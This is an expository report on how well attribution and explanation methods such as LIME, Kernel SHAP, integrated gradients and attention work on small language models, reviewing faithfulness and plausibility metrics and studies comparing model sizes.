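# How well explanation methods work on small language models

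## Small language models, kinds of explanation and how explanations are tested

A language model is a neural network that predicts or classifies text using a large set of learned numbers, called parameters. Nobody can read the reason for an answer directly from those numbers, so researchers have built methods that try to recover it. Some score each word of the input by how much it affected the output. Others have the model write out its reasons, trace the internal components behind the answer, or redesign the model so that part of it is readable from the start. The best-known scoring methods date from 2016 and 2017, before most of the models people now apply them to. Those models range from a few million parameters to hundreds of billions. How well the methods work on small models depends on the definition of "small", the method and the test.

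### What counts as small

There is no agreed boundary between small and large language models. Published upper limits fall at roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters, according to *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026), and some definitions depend instead on whether the model runs at a usable speed on consumer hardware. *Punching Above Their Weight* (Sood and Savelka, 2026) cites one paper that covers 100 million to 5 billion parameters, another that covers 1 to 9 billion and a third that goes up to about 30 billion. It also puts models below about 3 billion in a separate "tiny" class. *Less Is More* (2026), which deals with a phone app, gives 3 billion as the usual upper limit for "small" models, while *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, sets the limit near 20 billion.

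In this report, a small language model is one with up to about 10 billion parameters. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper, also put most small models in this range as of 2025. The range is wide. A chatbot with 10 billion parameters is more than 400 times the size of a classifier with 22 million, so a result means little without the model's parameter count.

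Memory limits which models can run on a phone or laptop. According to Sood and Savelka, the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, take 16.1 GB at the usual 16 bits per weight, and an iPhone 17 has 8 GB of memory in total. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B would fill that memory by itself, while Qwen3-1.7B needs 3.4 GB and leaves room for the operating system. On servers, small models are attractive because they use fewer resources. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* estimates that serving a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times more efficient, in latency, energy and computation, than serving one of 70 to 175 billion. Privacy is another common reason to use a small model. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to an outside company, although *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) points out that logs, disks and telemetry can still expose the records. Anyone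 who has a model's weights can also compute gradients or switch off internal components, which several explanation methods require and remote services seldom allow.

Small models are less capable than large ones. Without task-specific training, Qwen3-0.6B scored 25.58% on HellaSwag, a four-option sentence-completion test where guessing gives 25%. It reached 80.95% after Sood and Savelka trained it further on the task. *Less Is More* reports that small models told to answer in JSON, a data format, may translate the field names or break off partway through. This will be a problem for explanation methods that need the model to write in a fixed format, but not for those that only read off its probabilities.

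### Four routes to a small model

The simplest way to make a small language model is to train a small network from scratch, as was done for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters). Distillation instead trains a new network to imitate the output probabilities of a larger teacher model. DistilBERT (66 million parameters) was trained this way from Google's BERT. Pruning removes weights, attention heads or whole layers that contribute little to a trained model. It can zero out individual weights anywhere in the model or follow a pattern. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) describes a semi-structured variant in which at least N of every M neighbouring weights must be zero. Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. At 8 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 8B shrinks from 16.1 to 8.0 GB.

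How a small model was made determines what a researcher can compare it with. A pruned or quantized model can be compared with its original by applying the same explanation method to both on the same sentence. A distilled model can be compared with the teacher whose answers it learned to copy, but it may reach them by different internal steps. A model trained small can be compared only with larger related models, which differ from it in width, depth and often training data. Compression itself can also affect explanations. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) found that quantization generally made models' written explanations of their own answers somewhat worse and less faithful.

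In practice, developers combine these routes. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that the order matters because each step can change the function that the network computes. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026) covers 120 combinations on models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Quantization to 8 bits alone cut memory use by 40–45% and reduced accuracy by less than 0.5%. But using NF4, a 4-bit format, with L1 pruning, which removes the weights of smallest magnitude, broke the model in all 16 combinations tested, leaving output that looked fluent but made no sense.

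### The main families of explanation

A post-hoc explanation comes from a method applied after training that was not part of the model's design. An intrinsic explanation comes from parts of the model that were designed or trained to be readable. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes an intrinsic camp, which believes that only models designed for explanation can be explained, and a post-hoc camp, which believes that black-box models can be explained too, with effort. Most methods in common use are post-hoc.

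Perturbation methods change the input and observe how the output changes. The best known is LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced for use with any classifier. To explain a sentiment model's output for the review "The film was dull", LIME first represents the sentence as four on/off switches, one per word. It then makes variants by switching words off at random ("film was dull", "The dull"), runs the model on each variant and records the probability of "negative". Finally, it fits a linear model to the results, using at most *K* words and giving more weight to variants closer to the original. Each variant's weight is exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original sentence and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The coefficient on "dull" is that word's score.

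LIME spends nearly all its computing time running the model repeatedly, so a small language model takes less time to explain as well as to use. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a random forest using 5,000 variants, and about 10 minutes to explain each prediction of an image network. Because the variants are random, the scores are uncertain, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) traced this uncertainty to several sources.

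Kernel SHAP keeps the switches and the linear fit and changes the weights. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, started from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Add the words to an empty sentence in every possible order (24 orders for four words), note how far the output moves each time "dull" arrives, and average. With *F* the set of all *M* words and *f*(*S*) the output when only the words in *S* are present, the score of word *i* is

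$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

Lundberg and Lee proved that a LIME-style regression yields exactly these values if a variant with *s* words left gets the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

For a four-word sentence, the weight is 1/4 when one or three words remain and 1/8 when two remain. The full and empty sentences get infinite weight, which forces the scores to add up exactly to the difference between the model's outputs for these two sentences. LIME's weights don't guarantee this. The exact calculation needs all 2^*M* variants, so in practice Kernel SHAP samples them too. It also usually treats the words as independent, which is a strong assumption about language.

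Gradient methods look inside the network instead. A model receives each word as a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient tells how fast the output would change if one of those numbers moved slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a quick score per number, and adding these up gives a score per word. This breaks down where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable case, *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*). Between *x* = 0 and *x* = 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, yet the slope at 2 is zero, and so is the score. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a neutral baseline *x*′ to the actual input *x*:

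$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is therefore 0.5, and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in output. The scores always sum to the change in output, *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′). For text, the baseline can be an embedding of all zeros. The integral can be approximated well enough with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

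Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients are each backed by a proof that only one method satisfies a given list of requirements, yet they can assign credit differently. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley calculation splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues called the choice between the methods somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that the uniqueness proofs for integrated gradients fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so the requirements narrow the choice less than they appear to.

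Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, use attention weights to mix information between tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the network computes a set of weights that sum to one and uses them to average the other tokens' internal representations. The model already produces these weights when it runs, so reading them takes no extra computation. However, a large weight on a word doesn't necessarily mean that the word mattered, because earlier layers have already blended the words together. If the weight on "film" is large, the representation at that position may contain information that came from "dull". Madsen and colleagues make this point about older recurrent networks, and it also applies to transformers.

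In a self-explanation, the model states its own reasons in words or edits the input so that its answer would change. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sorts written explanations by whether the system answers first, explains first, or learns to produce both together. Chain of thought, in which the model reasons step by step before answering, is a form of explaining first. The fluency of these explanations is not evidence that they are accurate. One common check is to insert a word that changes the model's answer and see whether the explanation mentions that word.

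Scholars disagree on whether such texts are post-hoc or intrinsic explanations. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) classes them as intrinsic because the model forms them while it predicts. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) also require the readable part to belong to the computation that produces the output, so that changing it changes the output. A justification that the model writes after its answer does not meet that requirement.

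A circuit is a set of internal components that together carry out one behaviour, such as copying a name from earlier in the text. Researchers look for circuits by switching off or overwriting a component, such as an attention head, and measuring whether the behaviour gets worse. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists ACDC, an automated version of this search, among the post-hoc methods, with GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) as its test model. Gao and colleagues judge that such interventions give stronger evidence about local causes than input scores do, but the findings are so fine-grained that they are hard to combine into an account of the whole model.

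The last family of methods builds readable parts into the model itself. A Backpack language model gives every word in its vocabulary a fixed set of vectors, one for each sense, and predicts by adding them up with non-negative weights, so each contribution stays visible. B-cos models replace ordinary linear layers with ones that push the weights to line up with the input. Other designs route the prediction through named concepts. All of these designs still need testing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify, and they cite attention, which researchers took to be readable until experiments cast doubt on it.

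### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what drove the model's output, and plausible if it agrees with the reason people would give. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on distinguishing the two because an explanation can have one property without the other.

Ribeiro and colleagues gave a good example of an explanation that is faithful but implausible. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME identified "Posting", "Host" and "Re" as the deciding words. No person would pick those words, but the explanation was right about the classifier, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

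The opposite case, an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful, is more dangerous. A separate text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will produce convincing reasons with no guaranteed link to what the classifier did. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads such an explanation beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes it for the model's actual reasons. A measurable benefit to users is also weak evidence of faithfulness. In another of their thought experiments, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights contain no information about how the model works.

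### How the scores work

For input scores, the standard measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the words or sentences that support each answer. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted answer on input *x*, and let *r* be the tokens that the explanation picks out. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r)\qquad\text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

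Comprehensiveness is the fall in confidence when the chosen tokens go, and researchers read a higher value as more faithful. Sufficiency is the fall when only the chosen tokens stay, and lower is better. Either can turn negative, if the model grows more confident on the cut-down text. Plausibility needs a comparison with people. If *A* is the set of tokens that the method chose and *B* the set that a person marked, intersection over union is

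$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose a sentiment model gives a probability of 0.90 that "The film was dull" is negative, and an explanation method selects the word "dull". Without "dull" the probability falls to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. With "dull" alone it is 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Both scores are good because the prediction depends heavily on "dull", and that word alone is nearly enough to produce it. Suppose another method selects "was" and "dull", while a person marked only "dull". The two sets share one word out of two in total, so the IoU is 0.5. DeYoung and colleagues count only overlaps above 0.5 as a match, so this one would narrowly miss. Calculating IoU doesn't involve running the model, so it can measure plausibility but not faithfulness.

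Most methods give every token a score but don't specify how many to select. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and average the results. *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2024) uses 10, 30 and 50%, so comprehensiveness figures from the two studies are not on the same scale. Deleting tokens also leaves broken sentences that a model may never have seen in training, which is one of several faults that make removal scores hard to compare between models.

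The measures disagree even on a single model. The table gives ERASER's results for movie reviews, using a classifier built on BERT (110 million parameters in its base version). Agreement with people is measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the words that people marked rank near the top.

| Scoring method | Agreement with people (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
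|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed more with people about which words mattered, while LIME picked words whose removal hurt the model more. LIME's agreement with people was barely better than that of random scores. The two measures don't always favor different methods, though. On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, LIME beat attention on both, with 0.513 to 0.395 in agreement and 0.437 to 0.105 in comprehensiveness. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, later ran eight methods on movie reviews with XLM-RoBERTa-base (about 270 million parameters) and again found a different winner on each measure. DeepLIFT, a relative of integrated gradients, was the most faithful, and SHAP was the most plausible.

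Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will be faithful everywhere, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They propose measuring how faithful a method is on particular models and tasks. For small models, this leaves two questions. The first is whether a method works on a small model at all, meaning that its scores beat random ones on the same network and data. This can be hard to tell when the model is weak. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, ERASER's classifier had an F1 score of only 0.471 out of 1, and comprehensiveness ranged from 0.000 for random scores to only 0.028 for LIME. The second question is whether a method's quality on a small model predicts its quality at another size, for example whether someone who has checked LIME on a classifier with 22 million parameters can rely on it at 304 million or 8 billion.

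## Input attributions compared across models of different sizes

Researchers can test whether an attribution method that works at one model size also works at another by applying it to several sizes of one model family, on the same inputs, and comparing the scores. Few have done so, and the published comparisons mostly cover models below 7 billion parameters. Their results conflict on whether explanations become more or less faithful as models grow.

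### LIME on four sizes of DeBERTaV3

Heyen and colleagues ran LIME on four sizes of DeBERTaV3, a text encoder from Microsoft: xsmall (22 million parameters), small, base and large (304 million). In two of their datasets, MNLI and e-SNLI, the model reads a pair of sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The third, CoS-e, has commonsense questions with five possible answers each. The models were not trained on CoS-e, so the software converted its questions into sentence pairs.

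Because LIME was slow, Heyen and colleagues explained only 100 examples per dataset. They explained the model's answer even when it was wrong. The table shows their averages, with standard errors for comprehensiveness and for IoU, the overlap with the words that people marked. MNLI has no such marks.

| Dataset and measure | xsmall (22M) | small | base | large (304M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, comprehensiveness | 0.785 ± 0.022 | 0.817 ± 0.022 | 0.796 ± 0.027 | 0.823 ± 0.027 |
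| e-SNLI, comprehensiveness | 0.726 ± 0.022 | 0.724 ± 0.026 | 0.764 ± 0.025 | 0.778 ± 0.025 |
| CoS-e, comprehensiveness | 0.304 ± 0.018 | 0.316 ± 0.019 | 0.356 ± 0.020 | 0.391 ± 0.022 |
| e-SNLI, IoU | 0.282 ± 0.017 | 0.259 ± 0.016 | 0.254 ± 0.016 | 0.256 ± 0.017 |
| CoS-e, IoU | 0.233 ± 0.013 | 0.231 ± 0.014 | 0.235 ± 0.012 | 0.230 ± 0.012 |
| MNLI, accuracy | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.900 | 0.902 |
| e-SNLI, accuracy | 0.920 | 0.922 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
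| CoS-e, accuracy | 0.331 | 0.336 | 0.359 | 0.378 |

The largest model had the highest comprehensiveness on all three datasets, but only on CoS-e was the rise from the smallest model to the largest clearly more than chance would normally produce. That rise was 0.087, about three times the standard error of the difference (√(0.018² + 0.022²) ≈ 0.028). The rises on e-SNLI (0.052) and MNLI (0.038) were only 1.6 and 1.1 standard errors. Higher comprehensiveness suggests that LIME is more faithful on larger models, but even the CoS-e rise may come from the larger model's confidence, since a more confident model's predicted probability can drop more when words are removed.

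This calculation treats the two models' scores as independent. If both models explained the same 100 examples, comparing the scores example by example would be more sensitive. A correlation of about 0.4 between the scores would bring the e-SNLI rise to two standard errors, while MNLI would need about 0.7. The published averages don't show how correlated the scores are. The absolute level of comprehensiveness is also unclear, because Heyen and colleagues describe an average over three removal levels but give a formula that adds them up.

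### What the flat agreement with people means

Agreement with people did not improve with model size, but it was better than chance. People marked 19% of the words in an average e-SNLI example. Picking 19% at random would give an expected IoU of roughly 0.19 / (2 − 0.19) ≈ 0.105, while LIME scored at least 0.254 at every size. On CoS-e, where people marked 26%, chance gives about 0.15 and LIME scored about 0.23. By this measure, LIME's attributions were meaningful even for a model with 22 million parameters.

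Heyen and colleagues concluded that LIME's explanations must to some extent depart from what the models do internally, because larger models performed better but their explanations came no closer to human ones. This follows only if a better model reasons more like a person. A larger model may instead gain accuracy by using cues that people don't mark, as the newsgroup classifier did with the word "Posting". In that case, the IoU between perfectly faithful explanations and human ones would stay flat or even fall as model size increased.

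IoU also had little room to rise in this experiment. Accuracy on e-SNLI rose only from 92.0% to 93.2%, so the largest model would get about one more example right in 100 than the smallest. On CoS-e, every model got more than 60% of the questions wrong. In those cases LIME explained the wrong answer, while people had marked the words that supported the right one, so poor overlap would be expected however good LIME is.

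Heyen and colleagues noticed that their two results seemed to conflict, so they looked for a fault in the comprehensiveness metric. They found that neutral pairs generally scored lower than contradictions. This makes sense, because deleting the key words from a contradiction usually removes the contradiction, but deleting words from a neutral pair often leaves it neutral. The model's confidence then barely changes, even if LIME identified the words that mattered. A dataset's mix of labels can therefore raise or lower its comprehensiveness score.

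### Eight methods on GPT and OPT models

DeBERTaV3 classifies text, but most current language models generate it, and each generated token needs its own explanation. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) compared eight attribution methods on six generative models. Three belong loosely to the GPT family (354 million, 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters) and three to Meta's OPT family (350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion). The tasks were completing a sentence with a related word, answering "why" questions about short stories and continuing Wikipedia biographies.

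One of the eight methods was their own, ReAGent. It starts by giving the input tokens random importance scores. At each step it picks 30% of the tokens at random, replaces them with substitutes proposed by another language model, RoBERTa, and measures how far the probability of the target token falls. If the probability falls a lot, the scores of the replaced tokens rise and the others fall. It stops when replacing the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores still leaves the target among the model's top three predictions.

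Zhao and Shan measured faithfulness with softened versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They blanked out random parts of each token's embedding, in proportion to its attribution score, instead of deleting whole tokens, and measured the shift in the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary. Higher is better for both metrics. The table gives the logarithm of the ratio of each method's comprehensiveness to that of random attributions, averaged over the three tasks, so zero means no better than random.

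| Method | OPT 350M | OPT 1.3B | OPT 6.7B | GPT-2 354M | GPT-2 1.5B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 2.187 | 3.753 | 5.247 | 3.202 | 5.471 | 3.916 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.323 | 0.328 | 0.129 | 2.408 | 3.442 | 2.940 |
| LIME | 0.221 | −1.431 | −1.480 | 2.269 | 3.470 | 2.086 |
| Input × gradient | 0.243 | −0.120 | 0.188 | 1.939 | 2.640 | 1.860 |
| Attention (all layers) | 0.011 | 0.865 | 1.167 | 1.142 | 1.542 | 1.387 |
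| Attention rollout | −0.059 | 0.241 | 0.457 | 0.192 | 0.138 | −0.034 |

ReAGent ranked first on all six models. The order of the other methods depended more on model family than on size. Integrated gradients and LIME took the next two places on every GPT model. On the OPT models, integrated gradients was second at 350 million parameters, but attention ranked above it at 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion.

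The contrast between families is sharper in the significance tests, which compared each method with random scores six times per model, using two measures on each of three tasks. Integrated gradients beat random scores in four of the six tests on every GPT model, from 354 million to 6 billion parameters, but in only one, two and one of the six on the OPT models. Its results on a small GPT model would have predicted its performance fairly well on the larger GPT models but badly on OPT.

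LIME's negative averages on the two larger OPT models are weak evidence of a size effect. They come almost entirely from the story questions, where LIME scored −4.489 and −4.578, and neither score differed significantly from random. The evidence is stronger for attention, whose comprehensiveness rose with each increase in OPT model size on both the story questions and the biographies. Attention showed no such trend in the GPT models.

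The models differed in more than size. OpenAI made GPT-2, but EleutherAI made the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. For the largest OPT model, Zhao and Shan used Erebus, a version released by KoboldAI. ReAGent's results also varied with its settings. On the word-completion task with the 354-million-parameter GPT-2, its comprehensiveness ranged from 1.481 to 4.009 across seven settings, which is wider than the gap of 2.3 between the smallest and middle GPT models in the table. ReAGent's stopping rule resembles a sufficiency test, which may help it on these measures. It still scored worse than integrated gradients on sufficiency for GPT-J, at 1.008 compared with 1.147.

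### Multilingual models and their tokenizers

Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, reported a size effect opposite to that of Heyen and colleagues. They compared multilingual and monolingual models using five attribution methods on 15 tasks in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. They divided each faithfulness score by the score for random attributions, so 1 means no better than random, and higher is better for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

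Attributions were less faithful on XLM-R, a multilingual model with 278 million parameters, than on the corresponding single-language RoBERTa models, which have 83 to 125 million. The average gap was 0.100 in sufficiency and 0.226 in comprehensiveness. Zhao and Aletras suspected that model size explained the gap and repeated the experiment with XLM-R large (550 million parameters). The sufficiency gap grew to 0.186, but the comprehensiveness gap shrank slightly, to 0.197. They concluded that attributions become less faithful, relative to single-language models, as the multilingual model gets larger, but only the sufficiency results support this.

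In any case, the first of these comparisons provides little evidence about the effect of size. XLM-R base has more than twice as many parameters as the English RoBERTa, but nearly all of the difference is in the vocabulary. Both models store 768 numbers per token, which takes 192 million parameters for XLM-R's 250,000 tokens and 38 million for RoBERTa's 50,000. The rest of each model has about 86 million parameters, in 12 layers of the same width. Multilingual BERT (167 million parameters) and English BERT (109 million) also have about 86 million each outside the vocabulary. Moreover, multilingual BERT had more faithful attributions than English BERT, by 0.072 in sufficiency and 0.100 in comprehensiveness.

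Tokenization explains much of the gap for XLM-R. Its tokenizer splits 26.1% of English words into pieces, while RoBERTa's splits 7.6%. Before fine-tuning XLM-R, Zhao and Aletras replaced its tokenizer with the French RoBERTa's and left its layers unchanged. On French tasks, the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients rose from 1.069 to 1.435, compared with 1.667 for the French RoBERTa. For attention, it rose from 1.087 to 1.394, compared with 1.573. The new tokenizer closed about 60% of the gap in both cases.

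Removal tests are probably sensitive to how a model splits words into tokens because they delete a fixed share of the tokens. The Spanish word "desagradable" (unpleasant) is one token for Spanish BERT and three for multilingual BERT. If a test deletes one of the three, the model can still guess the word from the other two. When Zhao and Aletras used the softened measures, which disturb every token according to its score, the average gaps for XLM-R shrank to nearly zero (0.015 and −0.011).

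Zhao and Aletras tested the effect of size more cleanly by comparing the base (109 million parameters) and large (340 million) versions of English BERT. In the larger model, sufficiency for attention fell from 1.279 to 1.045 and comprehensiveness from 1.699 to 1.564. For integrated gradients, sufficiency rose slightly from 1.127 to 1.158 and comprehensiveness from 1.694 to 1.731. Of 16 averages by method or by task, 12 fell, three rose and one stayed the same, though many of these averages overlap.

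This does not necessarily contradict the rise Heyen and colleagues saw with LIME, because they reported raw comprehensiveness rather than its ratio to a random baseline. Suppose removing the top-scored words lowers a small model's confidence by 0.30 and removing random words lowers it by 0.15, while the same deletions lower a large model's confidence by 0.39 and 0.26. The raw score would be 30% higher for the large model, but the ratio would fall from 2.0 to 1.5. Without random scores for DeBERTaV3 at each size, we cannot tell whether LIME improved or the larger models reacted more to any deletion.

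### Training data and built-in preferences

The amount of training data can also change the explanations for a model of fixed size. In *Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores*, Zhou, Adel and colleagues (2024) trained BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on datasets ranging from eight examples to the full 11,931 tweets and 549,367 sentence pairs. They adapted the models either by ordinary fine-tuning or with a prompt, which turns the task into filling a blank ("It was ___"). The prompted models gave more plausible attributions than the fine-tuned ones when there was little data, but the difference was no longer significant when there was plenty. Shapley value sampling, which estimates the Shapley values that SHAP is based on, was more plausible overall than attention or integrated gradients.

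A study of model size must therefore also use matching training data. A small classifier fine-tuned on a few dozen examples may have implausible explanations because it has barely learned the task.

Zhou and colleagues also compared RoBERTa-large with Vicuna, a chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA, using 100 test examples from each dataset. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, give the sizes as 355 million and 13 billion parameters, which puts Vicuna just above the range of small models. They see no clear effect of size in the results. Shapley value sampling agreed with people slightly better on Vicuna than on RoBERTa (0.59 against 0.56 on tweets, 0.55 against 0.50 on sentence pairs). Attention agreed with people less well on Vicuna than on RoBERTa (0.47 against 0.56 on tweets, 0.43 against 0.53 on sentence pairs), and its score for Vicuna on sentence pairs was below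 the 0.476 that random scores achieved on that dataset. But Vicuna was given its eight training examples in the prompt, while RoBERTa had some of its weights adjusted using them, and the two architectures differ, so size is only one possible cause of the differences in agreement.

An attribution method can also have biases that depend on the model and are unrelated to the task. Kamp and colleagues trained BERT (110 million parameters) and ModernBERT (149 million) on random sequences of tokens with random labels, so there was nothing to learn and both models performed at chance. An unbiased method would give its top score equally often to each position. The plain gradient on ModernBERT was strongly biased toward the start of the text, while integrated gradients was more even across positions but biased toward full stops over commas. Where one model showed more bias by position, the other tended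 to show more bias by word, and the newer, larger model was not less biased overall. Attributions for two sizes of a model could therefore highlight different words even if both models rely on the same evidence.

### Newer comparisons on generative models

Two studies from 2026 apply attribution to current generative models of several sizes. In *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales*, Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA 3B, Mistral 7B and Mistral-Small 22B to turn building regulations into Python code. For each model, they removed each word of a regulation in turn, except common words such as "the", and recorded the change in the log probability of the target code. They then compared the lists of scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and near 0 for unrelated ones.

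The similarity was 0.355 between the 3B and 7B models, 0.208 between 7B and 22B and 0.156 between 3B and 22B. Shi and colleagues concluded that larger models develop distinct ways of reading a rule. In a regulation on headroom in car parks, only the 22B model gave a high score to the required height of 2.2 metres.

These numbers come from 15 regulations, and the 3B model belongs to a different family from the other two. Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned the same LLaMA 3B in three ways and compared the results on 79 regulations. The attributions from full fine-tuning had a similarity of only 0.288 to those from QLoRA, which saves memory by storing the base model at 4 bits and training a small set of extra weights. Changing the training method on one model thus altered the attributions at least as much as switching from LLaMA 3B to Mistral 7B. Shi and colleagues did not test whether any of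 the attributions were faithful, and they warn that the scores don't measure correctness.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, compared Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They looked at failures on standard benchmarks and asked why the model preferred a particular wrong token to a correct one. They took the difference between the model's scores for the two tokens, which removes whatever raised both equally. Their method, AttnLRP, passes this difference backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer until it reaches the words of the prompt.

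This design suits comparisons between sizes because every model can be tested on the same pair of tokens, but it discards most of the data. Tan and colleagues kept a failure only if substituting the correct token fixed it and the model had clearly preferred the wrong one. Of 265 failures on IFEval, a test of following instructions, 20.8% (about 55) qualified, compared with 40.7% of failures on mathematics problems. They found the attributions informative for some failures but not for all.

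### Studies of a single small model

Much applied work uses only one model, so it cannot show the effect of size. For example, *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared integrated gradients, attention rollout and Kernel SHAP on DistilBERT (66 million parameters), fine-tuned to classify short movie-review sentences as positive or negative. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers into one score per token. Kancharla judged integrated gradients the most stable and intuitive, since it picked out words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". Rollout was fastest but often highlighted punctuation and the marker at the start of the input. SHAP's scores changed noticeably from run to run.

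Kancharla did not run a removal test, and judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted words "plausibly influence the model's prediction", which is a test of plausibility. If a classifier relied on punctuation, rollout would look bad by this standard even if it correctly highlighted the punctuation. His verdict on SHAP also comes from one setup, in which he had to reshape the inputs to make Kernel SHAP run. Zhou and colleagues found Shapley-based scores more plausible than integrated gradients on BERT and RoBERTa, and Dhaini and colleagues found the same on XLM-RoBERTa.

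Adding more methods to such a study would not make up for the missing test. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) checked several methods against the measured effect of switching off or amplifying a model's internal features. The methods' scores correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but agreed poorly with the measured effects. These methods scored internal features rather than input words, but methods of either kind can agree because they share the same errors.

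A clinical study by Foppen and colleagues used a larger model and fewer examples. They applied integrated gradients to Qwen-2.5-1.5B on 20 breast cancer cases and found that the highest-scored tokens matched the clinical factors they expected. The model ran on a consumer graphics card, without sending data to a cloud service, which is good evidence that hospitals can compute attributions locally for a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Foppen and colleagues also conclude that small models can provide the traceability that regulators require, but 20 cases are too few to establish this. Even if the tokens had matched expectations in all 20, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Agreement with clinical expectations also doesn't show that the attributions are faithful. If the model had relied on an irrelevant detail, a faithful method would have matched those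 expectations less well than a method that always highlights medical terms.

### What an attribution costs

These studies are so small partly because of the computation they require. A transformer performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes. For an input of 100 tokens, one forward pass takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations at 300 million parameters and 1.6 × 10¹² at 8 billion. LIME with 1,000 altered copies of the input needs 1,000 forward passes. Integrated gradients with 50 steps needs 50 forward passes and 50 backward passes. Each backward pass takes about as many operations as a forward pass because the method needs gradients only for the input, not for the weights, so the total is equivalent to about 100 forward passes.

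| Method, for a 100-token input | Equivalent passes | 300 million parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 2 | 1.2 × 10¹¹ operations | 3.2 × 10¹² operations |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 100 | 6 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Removing each token in turn | 101 | 6.1 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| LIME, 1,000 copies | 1,000 | 6 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |

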